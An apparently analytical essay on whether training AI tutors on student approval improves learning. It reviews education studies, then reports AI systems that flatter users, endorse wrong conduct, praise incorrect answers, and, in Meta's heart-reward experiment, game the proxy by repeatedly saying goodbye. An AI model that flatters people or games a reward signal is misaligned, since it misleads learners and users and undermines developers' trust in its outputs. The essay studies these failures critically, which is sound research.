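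Sun, Su and colleagues (2025) waited a week before testing, so *Laparoscopic suturing training using positive or negative feedback* offers better evidence on lasting skill. Forty-two medical students trained in keyhole surgery for two hours with emotional encouragement, critical remarks or no feedback. Skill scores rose by 76.8% with encouragement, 62.0% with criticism and 11.2% with no feedback. The encouraged students also felt more competent and less tense than the criticised ones.

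This result suggests that encouragement can be useful. Perhaps two hours of training gave it time to affect how hard students tried, whereas the students in the 2006 experiment had only one more knot to tie. Either way, these trials give developers no reason to make a tutor harsh. Students don't necessarily learn from a model they dislike, so a developer could not fix an approval-based reward by reversing its sign.

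### Feeling that one has learned

Research on whole lessons has used larger samples than these trials to find out whether students can tell how much they have learned.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared passive and active teaching in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided the students between two rooms for two class meetings, one about forces in balance and the other about fluids. In the passive version of each class, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active version, students first tried the same problems in small groups while the instructor walked around to help, and then saw the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. A researcher who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the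 tests, and the instructors did not see the tests.

At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and answered twelve multiple-choice questions. The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after passive lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. They were also more likely to want all their physics courses taught like the lecture. The lecture resembled a tutor that shows students the solution straight away, and the active class one that makes them try first, so a model trained on these students' ratings would learn to show the solution.

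Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that students misjudged how much they learned because smooth explanations made them feel they were learning and struggling made them feel they weren't. In interviews with 17 students, 15 said the active classes were disjointed, and 10 worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. Students who thought the instructor was effective rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the analysis controlled for that opinion, the teaching method no longer predicted how students rated their learning. This fits the researchers' explanation, but both ratings came from the same survey, and a student who enjoyed the class may simply have given high ratings throughout.

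Students who knew more physics beforehand were better at judging their own learning. This is a problem for training a tutor on ratings, because the students who most need a tutor may give the least accurate ratings.

Explaining the problem to students may help. In another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term describing the evidence for active learning and warning students that their feelings could mislead them. By the end of term, over 65% said their opinion of active learning's effectiveness had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. The course had no comparison group, so some students might have changed their minds without the talk.

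The test came minutes after each class, so this experiment too measured performance, and it concerned teaching methods, not comments on students' own work.

### A replication with the opposite sign

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same design with 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine. The classes covered high blood pressure and how to read electrocardiograms. In the active sessions, teams discussed each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. In the lectures, the instructor talked through the same questions without team discussion.

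The active sessions again produced better test scores, by 0.27 standard deviations. But this time students also felt they had learned more in them, by 0.56 standard deviations, which is as large as the difference at Harvard but in the opposite direction.

One plausible reason is that the medical students were used to working in teams from their first year. They also had only a minute or two to struggle with each question, while the physics students worked through whole problems. If these differences explain the result, how people rate a demanding tutor will depend on what they are used to and how long the tutor leaves them stuck.

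Even here, the ratings were a poor guide to who had benefited. Students with above-average grades the year before gained almost nothing from the active sessions (0.05 standard deviations), while students with lower grades gained 0.43 standard deviations more than they did. Yet the higher-achieving students felt they had learned 0.48 standard deviations more in the active sessions. A developer who relied on their ratings would have adopted the right method, but for students it barely helped.

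### When ratings move and learning does not

In some experiments, teachers earned better ratings without affecting how much students learned. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning* compared two versions of a lecture by the same instructor. In one, the instructor used gestures, varied their tone and moved around. In the other, they hunched over a podium and read from notes in a monotone. People who heard the lively version rated the instructor as more effective and thought they had learned more. But the two groups did equally well on a memory test, whether they took it immediately or a day later. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) describes this as a common pattern. Language models nearly always write smoothly and confidently, so the same illusion could easily affect their ratings.

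Learning can also improve while ratings stay the same. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop. In one, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data. In the other, they heard about the experiment and analysed existing data. Students in the hands-on version showed greater knowledge, but did not report higher evaluations or satisfaction. With only 39 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. If the ratings really were equal, training a model on them would not have favoured the version that taught more.

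### Do highly rated teachers teach more?

Universities have used students' ratings to judge teaching for decades, so there is far more evidence about teachers than about individual comments. Most of this evidence consists of correlations (*r*), which range from −1 to 1. A positive *r* means that teachers with higher ratings tend to have students who learn more, a negative *r* means that their students tend to learn less, and an *r* of zero means that ratings do not help predict learning.

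To estimate how closely student ratings of teachers track learning, researchers usually take a course with many sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same exam, and compare the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. In 1981 Cohen combined 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43. Hundreds of later works cited this result as evidence that students can recognise good teaching.

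Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that Cohen had given every study equal weight, although some compared as few as five sections. With five sections, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to show implausibly strong correlations, and several in Cohen's analysis exceeded 0.9. When Uttl and colleagues corrected for this, Cohen's data gave a correlation of 0.27.

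They then compiled their own set of 97 studies. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.12 after the correction for small studies. Part of the remaining correlation may have come from differences between students rather than between teachers, since students usually choose their sections, and a section of able students may both enjoy the course and do well in it. In the 34 studies that took earlier ability or knowledge into account, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07.

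Ratings and learning could have a small positive relationship, although Uttl and colleagues conclude that they are unrelated. The correlation of 0.12 was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the larger studies that accounted for ability gave an estimate of 0.08. But even a correlation of 0.12 would mean that ratings account for only about 1% of the differences in exam scores between sections.

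Exams at the end of a course may not show what students retain. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) addressed this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take further mathematics and engineering courses after introductory calculus, whatever they thought of it. All introductory calculus students sit the same exams, and professors share the marking, so professors cannot raise their own students' grades by marking generously. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor affected students' grades in calculus and in the later courses.

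When Carrell and West ranked the professors, ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with students' success in calculus but −0.31 with success in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Less experienced professors tended to get better results in calculus, while more experienced professors' students did better afterwards. They can only speculate about the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and perhaps the less experienced ones stuck closely to what it covered while the others taught for deeper understanding.

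The negative result is less certain than the two correlations suggest. All six rating questions that the researchers report were negatively related to later success, but only three of those relationships were statistically significant at the usual level. Professors also made only a small difference to each student, since a calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised later grades by about 0.05 standard deviations. Still, the study is a warning to developers about immediate tests as well as ratings, because choosing professors by their students' scores on an immediate exam would also have favoured many of the wrong ones.

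### What training would do with each kind of correlation

The relationship between ratings and performance varied across these studies. Higher ratings went with lower performance when students compared corrections with empty compliments, and when Harvard students compared effortful learning with easier learning. The relationship was positive when kind words came with useful information. Among ordinary university teachers, ratings had a correlation close to zero with students' final exam performance and may have been negatively correlated with their performance in later courses.

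The difference between a negative correlation and one near zero becomes more important the harder a developer trains on ratings. As a simple example, suppose a model writes several comments on an essay and a reward model picks the one that people would rate highest. If ratings and teaching value both follow bell curves, the expected teaching value of the winner is

*r* × (expected rating of the winner)

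Both values are in standard deviations from the average comment. The best-rated of 10 comments would be rated about 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the best-rated of 100 about 2.51. The table shows what the teaching value of these comments would be if the correlations found for teachers also held for comments.

| Correlation between ratings and learning | Best-rated of 10 | Best-rated of 100 |
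|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (Cohen's original estimate) | +0.66 | +1.08 |
| 0.12 (Uttl and colleagues, all studies) | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| −0.06 (Uttl and colleagues, accounting for ability) | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| −0.31 (Carrell and West, later courses) | −0.48 | −0.78 |

If the correlation is negative, the reward model does more damage the more comments it has to choose from. If the correlation is near zero, using it mostly wastes effort, because the comments it picks are more pleasant but teach about as well as the rest. These figures are relative to how much comments differ in teaching value. If comments differed as little as the calculus professors did, a loss of 0.78 standard deviations would lower a student's later results by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

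Training a model on ratings is still unsafe when their correlation with learning is near zero, because that correlation covers only the behaviour researchers observed. Professors who want good ratings still have a syllabus to cover. A heavily trained model has fewer such limits and may produce responses no professor would give, such as praise with no information in it. Boehler and colleagues tested this extreme, and students liked the praise but learned almost nothing from it.

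An average near zero can also come from strong relationships that cancel out. Active classes lowered the feeling of learning in the physics courses and raised it by the same amount at the medical school, so pooling the two results would suggest students had no preference. But a model trained on the physics students' ratings would learn to explain the answers, while one trained on the medical students' ratings would learn to ask questions first. Both groups scored higher when they had to try the questions themselves.

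## What happened when AI systems were trained on approval

OpenAI and Meta have each described what their chatbots did after users' immediate reactions gained more influence over training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

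In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller explanation on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

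Changing the weights of the signals can make flattery score higher overall than honesty, even if no signal scores flattery higher than before. Suppose the main signal scores an honest comment one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering comment two points higher. If the weights are 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for thumbs, the honest comment scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it scores lower by 0.2.

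OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks didn't test for. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts and later called that the wrong decision. Part of the problem was that training had rewarded approval and the user trial also measured approval, so a good result was no evidence that the model was giving better answers. A developer who trains an AI tutor on students' ratings and then checks it with a satisfaction survey would have the same problem.

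OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when users like the model. Its diagnosis was an early assessment, and neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

### Training on heart reactions

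In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted user approval. As the sign of approval, they used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot, and they trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would receive one. All three versions also had rewards for safety and for helpfulness, as predicted by a model trained on expert annotators' choices. The researchers assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

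| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Training affected the chatbot's manner much more widely than it affected hearts, making the chatbot more cheerful and increasing its use of exclamation marks. The frequent goodbyes were proxy gaming. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished.

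Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Many of these questions may have been just offers of further help, but a tutor that learned to end conversations instead of asking questions would give students fewer chances to think. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

The drop in helpfulness is surprising because Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. They attribute the drop to the fixed amount of training, since more weight on hearts leaves less for the other goals. The comparison version was trained only on helpfulness and safety, so the result shows that hearts were a poor substitute for the annotators' judgements, but not that they made the chatbot less helpful than it was before training.

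### How people rate flattery about their conduct

These two cases involved many kinds of conversation, but controlled experiments can show more precisely what people reward. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed advice-seekers' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts where the community had judged that the writer was wrong.

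The researchers then ran three experiments, including the two in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, with 2,405 people in total. In two of the three, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. But they were 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism. A reward based on quality ratings would have favoured the replies that made people less likely to admit a mistake.

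One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, which made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to people's judgements of their own behaviour. Removing friendly phrases may therefore not solve the problem, because a model can endorse a bad decision in a neutral voice. Developers also cannot simply ask raters to reward honesty, since participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

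Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so people may have been reacting against criticism more than seeking flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment with a neutral option. Its 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Nearly half preferred one of the other two, so flattery does not always gain more approval.

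### Flattering feedback on people's work

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that models gave kinder feedback on a piece of work if users said they had written it or liked it. They also found that people's choices can favour responses that agree with the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) repeated the feedback test with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on arguments, mathematics and poems. The study compared the model's comments on the same work with and without a remark from the user, and a language model judged which comments were more positive.

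| User's remark | Ordinary model | Model told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| Wrote the work | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| Did not write the work | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| Dislikes the work | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the remark made the feedback more positive. If remarks had no effect, every figure would be near 50%. Based on these figures, a student who says they like their proof will usually get more positive feedback than one who submits the same proof without saying so. Telling the model to judge the work on its merits reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

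*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and found praise such as "Good work" even when the answers were incorrect. Its researchers suggest that training on human preferences may be responsible, though they did not test this. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that simple prompts imitating students substantially biased the accuracy of models' answers. A model that tends to confirm what students already believe will help those who are right and mislead those who are wrong, which could widen the gap between them.

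One hypothesis, from the newsletter Interconnects, is that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. A student who rates comments on their own essay is in the same position, so asking a teacher to rate the comments instead might help.

### Whether flattery made the work worse

A preference for flattery would matter less if flattering feedback worked just as well. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two faulty programs. For one they used a chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas, and for the other a chatbot that corrected them.

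With the correcting chatbot, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average. With the agreeable one they achieved 5%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Yet their ratings of the two chatbots as helpful, reliable and enjoyable did not differ significantly. They gave the correcting chatbot more credit for offering alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more with it. In this experiment, asking students whether their program had improved would have been more useful than asking whether the chatbot helped.

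One student insisted that a program was not overfitting. The chatbot correctly said that it was, which means the program was learning the quirks of its training examples instead of general patterns. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot less reliable because of this correction. Training on that rating would have penalised an accurate correction.

Bo and colleagues also asked students, before and after they used the chatbot, how confident they were in 12 statements about each program. The correcting chatbot reduced students' confidence in their mistaken beliefs, while the agreeable one had no significant effect on it. This is some evidence about learning, but the students answered immediately afterwards, and the chatbots did not differ significantly in how many correct beliefs students ended up with.

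Naveed and Fain found no such harm in a study of writing. They asked 198 people to draft two emails, get AI feedback at least twice and revise them. On a scale from 0 to 5, the emails improved by 0.34 points when the AI was told to put accuracy first, and by 0.24 to 0.32 points with the ordinary model and two deliberately sycophantic versions. After accounting for the quality of the first drafts, the researchers detected no differences in final quality. The emails may have been too easy for better advice to matter much.

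A separate group of 200 people discussed public policy with the same four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model, even though the accuracy-first version had been told to be respectful. Its instructions changed both its tone and how often it agreed, so people may have disliked either or both of these changes. The study also cannot show whether the people writing emails would have given similar ratings.

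Both studies measured what people did with the chatbot or believed just after using it, but not whether they could do a similar task alone a week later. At least one trial of an AI tutor has found lower scores on an unaided exam, but it did not test flattery. The evidence so far shows that training on approval can reward flattery, and that flattery can harm people's work on some tasks. It does not show how much learning people lose when developers train a model this way.

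### Do developers still train on ratings?

OpenAI's documents suggest that it has reduced the risk of training on immediate ratings without giving them up, so replacing them with a measure of learning would address a current problem. In August 2025, OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of the feedback change.

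OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more specific remedy. OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. But the system still learned from people's preferences in another way. A router chose which of several models answered each message, and OpenAI continuously trained it on signals that included how often users preferred the responses and measured correctness.

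Long-term measures can also reward pleasing people. OpenAI looks at whether people return to ChatGPT as a sign that it is useful. But Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that flattery made people more inclined to return. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta's chatbot in the second week. A student may return to a tutor because it teaches well or because it does the homework, and a count of visits cannot distinguish the two.

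The effects of a reward can also outlast the training that used it. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI describes how a reward for a playful style, meant for one optional personality, produced a verbal habit that spread beyond that personality. Developers had reused some of the model's own responses as examples in later training. The reward did not come from users' ratings, but flattering habits could plausibly spread the same way.

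These documents cover only two companies, and none gives the current weight of user ratings. But they show that it would be unrealistic to compare a reward for learning with a reward based on approval alone. A reward for learning would have to improve on a mixture that includes approval, correctness, safety and, at OpenAI, a direct penalty for sycophancy.

### A tutor that adapts to students' choices

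Researchers are also developing ways to give each student the kind of answer that student prefers. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces TutorDuel, a set of tutoring questions with answers in six styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions and a concise cheat sheet. The paper's system shows two answers to each question, and the student picks one. The system uses these choices to decide which styles to show next, without retraining the language model.

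Puech and colleagues score the system by its regret, which measures how far the two answers fall short of the student's favourite:

regret = 2 × (value of the favourite) − (value of answer 1) − (value of answer 2)

Suppose a student's three favourite styles have values of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Showing the second and third gives a regret of 2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.7. The system must always show two different styles, so even the best pair gives a regret of 0.2, and only 0.5 of the 0.7 was avoidable.

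The students were simulated by a language model, which read a description of each student and chose the answer that student would prefer. On three groups of 350 new students, the method removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable regret that would result from choosing styles at random. This was partly because it learned from earlier students; a version that started afresh with each student removed only 27 to 30%.

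The values in the formula represent only preferences. If a student likes cheat sheets, the system succeeds by showing more of them, even if guiding questions would teach that student more. The Harvard physics students who felt they learned more from lectures might well have led such a tutor to ask fewer questions. Because the system learns across students, it could also apply such a preference to new students who have made few choices of their own.

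Puech and colleagues did not measure satisfaction or learning in real people. They warn that the style a student prefers may not best support learning, and recommend that any tutor in real use combine students' choices with measures of what they learn.

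## Scoring feedback with rubrics drawn from research

The meta-analyses suggest some criteria for a rubric, but they report averages across many studies, and a model judge has to score one comment at a time. Each finding therefore has to become a question the judge can answer by reading.

### From findings to questions

| Finding | Question for the judge | What the judge must see |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an error helps more than marking it wrong | Does the comment identify the step that went wrong and describe the problem accurately? | The task, the student's work and a correct solution |
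| Students need to know what to do next | Could the student start on the suggested step without asking what it means? | The task and the student's work |
| Feedback on change since the last attempt does well | Does the comment name something that got better or worse? | Both attempts |
| Drawing attention to the self goes with poor results | Is the comment free of remarks about the student's talent, character or rank? | The comment |
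| Praise adds little and may do harm | Does every positive remark name something the student did correctly? | The comment and the student's work |

The last two questions are the easiest to answer and have the strongest evidence behind them. The first is much harder because the judge has to find the student's mistake before it can tell whether the comment identifies it.

The question about change doesn't apply to a first attempt. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM team (2025) let human reviewers mark a criterion "Not applicable" and asked them why. A model judge needs the same option, or training may reward the tutor for inventing comparisons with earlier drafts that don't exist.

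A comment can also pass these tests and still have the effect they are meant to prevent. "This is the third time you have made this mistake" doesn't mention talent, but a student could easily take it as a remark about talent. Kluger and DeNisi's theory is about where people direct their attention, and a comment's wording is only a clue to that.

Some findings cannot become rubric questions of this kind because they depend on the learner. The text of a comment does not show how confident the student was in a wrong answer, how much they already know, how hard they find the question or how committed they are to the goal, all of which affect what feedback will help.

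Earlier messages can give hints about the learner, such as two failed attempts in a row, but few tutoring systems use them systematically. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and found that only 20 explicitly estimated the learner's state. Of those, 14 used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next.

### Two comments on one mistake

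Suppose a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. One tutor replies, "Great effort! You're really talented at fractions. Have another look and remember the rule for adding. You can do it!" Another replies more specifically, "You added the top numbers, then the bottom numbers. Compare 2/5 with 1/2. Which is larger, and could that be right?" The comparison exposes the error because the pupil added something to a half and got less than a half.

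The table shows scores for both comments on the five questions and on two criteria that often appear in published rubrics, withholding the answer and using an encouraging tone. It also gives two possible sets of weights. This is the pupil's first attempt, so the comparison with an earlier one does not count.

| Criterion | Warm comment | Specific comment | Weight, ignoring tone | Weight, favouring tone |
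|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gives a usable next step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Compares with the last attempt | – | – | – | – |
| Avoids judging the person | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Avoids empty praise | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Withholds the answer | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Has an encouraging tone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total, ignoring tone** | **0.30** | **1.00** | | |
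| **Total, favouring tone** | **0.65** | **0.50** | | |

Which comment scores higher depends on the weights. If tone has weight *w* and the other five criteria share the rest equally, the warm comment scores 0.3 + 0.7*w* and the specific one scores 1 − *w*. The warm comment scores higher only when tone has more than about 41% of the weight, which few developers would choose deliberately. Small disagreements about weights would not change the result here, but they could when two comments are closer in quality.

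Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler rubric for mathematics feedback. A judge answers yes or no to five questions: whether the feedback is correct (C), avoids revealing the answer (R), makes a helpful suggestion (S), diagnoses the error (D) and has a positive tone (P). Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and the score is

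*s* = C × (C + R + S + D + P) / 5

Multiplying by C means that incorrect feedback scores zero, however good it is otherwise. The specific comment on the fractions would score 0.8, losing a point only for tone. The warm one would score 0.6 for being correct, not revealing the answer and sounding positive, even though it gives the pupil almost no help. In one of the paper's examples, the comment "It looks like you have simplified, but not fully" also scores 0.6. It identifies what is wrong with the pupil's fraction but has a neutral tone and offers no suggestion. These two comments score the same because the equal weights make an encouraging tone count as much as a correct diagnosis.

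### Should feedback give the answer?

Both sets of weights reward a tutor for withholding the answer. In their meta-analyses, however, Kluger and DeNisi found a larger average effect for feedback that gave the correct solution, and Wisniewski and colleagues found the largest effects for feedback with the most information. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria of four benchmarks for AI tutors. In all four, a good tutor withholds the answer, gives minimal hints instead of full explanations, addresses the student's particular mistake, asks guiding questions and keeps to the topic.

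Timing could explain the conflict. The studies in the meta-analysis gave people solutions to work they had already done, whereas a chatbot often steps in while a student is still working. Telling the pupil that the answer is 5/6 before they have tried the sum leaves them nothing to practise. In *PEARL*, a system for training mathematics tutors, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define answer leakage as revealing the answer or a decisive calculation too early, and their judge penalises tutors for it. Once the student has made enough attempts, is still stuck or asks for an explanation, a direct one may be appropriate.

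But timing is only part of the explanation. Scarlatos and colleagues' rubric covers feedback on multiple-choice questions that a pupil has already answered wrongly, and revealing the answer still lowers the score by 0.2. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build automatic judges of AI tutors. Every dialogue in the competition contains a student's mistake, so the student has already tried, yet the organisers define good guidance as help that does not reveal the answer immediately.

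Whether the pupil will try the same problem again may matter more. If so, revealing 5/6 turns the second attempt into copying. If the pupil is moving on, withholding the answer may leave the mistake uncorrected.

The outcome that researchers measured could also explain some of the conflict. Kluger and DeNisi's analysis mostly covered performance, and seeing the solution can improve performance without improving learning. But people who write tutoring rubrics usually want students to solve new problems alone.

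Kulhavy and colleagues' reading experiment seems to contradict this, because readers who received only the correct answers did best later. But the questions were about a passage, so the answers were what the readers needed to learn. In arithmetic, a pupil who remembers that 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 may still be unable to add 1/4 and 2/5.

A trial could test both explanations together by giving some pupils a worked solution after their first wrong attempt and others only after their second. All pupils would then take one test on the same problem straight away and another on new problems a week later. Without such evidence, a conditional criterion is easier to defend than a ban on giving answers. The tutor would lose points for giving the answer before a real attempt, and also for continuing to hint after hints have failed. The LearnLM rubric partly does this, with one item against giving away answers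 too quickly and another against withholding information unproductively, but it leaves reviewers to judge when each applies.

Neagu and colleagues analysed 9,490 chats from nine datasets and found that students using real chatbots followed the tutor's hints and questions less often than benchmarks assume. In one chat, the tutor guided the student until the student demanded the answer, and the tutor then gave it. Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing the hints is not always bad, since the tutor's approach may not suit what the student is trying to learn. A judge that reads only the tutor's messages would give a good question the same score whether or not the student tried to answer it.

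### How well model judges match people

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its scores with people's. Scarlatos and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 80 comments that they and a graduate student with extensive teaching experience also scored. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 76% of the time on average. Agreement was highest on whether a comment revealed the answer (91%) and lowest on whether it diagnosed the error (68%). GPT-4's total scores correlated with the humans' totals at 0.56.

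GPT-4 tended to accept feedback that sounded convincing. In one question, a shop reduces a jacket by 20% and a loyalty card takes a further 10% off the sale price, for a total reduction of 28%. A pupil answered 8%, and the feedback suggested they had added the two discounts. Adding them gives 30%, so the diagnosis was wrong, but GPT-4 marked it as correct.

The BEA competition tested more recent judges on four similar criteria. Over 50 teams entered systems that had to label each tutor reply "Yes", "To some extent" or "No" on each criterion. The last column of the table shows macro F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a judge misses cases of a label or uses it wrongly. All three labels count equally, however rare they are.

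| Criterion | Accuracy from always choosing the commonest label | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that there is a mistake | 74% | 88% | 72 |
| Points to where it is | 58% | 77% | 60 |
| Gives helpful guidance | 53% | 71% | 58 |
| Makes the next step clear | 49% | 76% | 71 |

A judge could reach 74% accuracy by answering "Yes" every time, so 88% is less impressive than it sounds. The best systems did worst on guidance, probably the criterion that matters most for learning. All the teams correctly gave "That was a very good try!" a "No" for making the next step clear, so obvious empty praise is easy to catch. But on average, their labels differed from the human ones for 37% of expert tutors' replies, compared with only 20% of GPT-4's. A reward from such judges would therefore be least reliable for expert teaching, which developers most want to encourage.

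A judge can also choose the better of two replies instead of labelling each criterion. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model to do this in *MathTutorBench*. For many of the training pairs, they counted each reply's desirable features, such as asking a probing question, and treated the reply with more of them as better. They tested the model on 482 examples in which an expert had rewritten a novice teacher's reply, and it preferred the expert's version 84% of the time. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges did so less than 70% of the time, and reward models trained on ordinary chat preferences did only slightly better than chance. This is direct evidence that a model trained to predict what people like in a chatbot has learned little about what experts value in a tutor.

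MathTutorBench's reward model did much worse on complete tutoring dialogues. Chang and colleagues asked two experienced teachers to compare 300 pairs of these dialogues, each with a simulated student, and to settle any disagreements through discussion. The model matched the teachers' choices on 50.7% of the pairs, which is about chance. Macina and colleagues had built it to score single replies, so whole dialogues may have been too different from its training data. Experts in their test also tended to ask questions where novices gave answers, so a judge could do well by detecting that one difference.

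PEARL's reward model scores dialogues on eight criteria: accuracy, answer leakage, completeness, mental load, questioning, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student and emotional support. It agreed with the teachers on 82.0% of the pairs, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.1. Its agreement was 94.3% on pairs that another model had scored far apart, but 69.3% on pairs with close scores. The close pairs become more important as training proceeds, because once a tutor has stopped making its worst mistakes, most of its dialogues will be similar in quality.

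### What agreement with teachers proves

Agreement with teachers shows that a model can stand in for them. If teachers can reliably recognise feedback that improves learning, agreement would also show that the model can recognise it, but none of these comparisons tested whether teachers can.

Teachers do not always agree when they score feedback. Scarlatos and colleagues measured agreement between their human scorers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.29 for tone to 0.53 for correctness and diagnosis. The BEA organisers got higher agreement, averaging about 0.65 on a similar measure, after writing detailed definitions. Better definitions make scorers more consistent, but scorers who agree could still all be rewarding the wrong thing.

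Educators' judgements also depend on the role they are playing. The LearnLM team asked 189 educators to act as students and chat with pairs of AI models, then asked 206 educators and experts to review the conversations. Nobody knew which model was which. The educators playing students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goal, but the reviewers clearly preferred Gemini, which is Google's own model. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but added that it was a poor tutor. The reviewers may well have been right, but nobody was tested on what they had learned.

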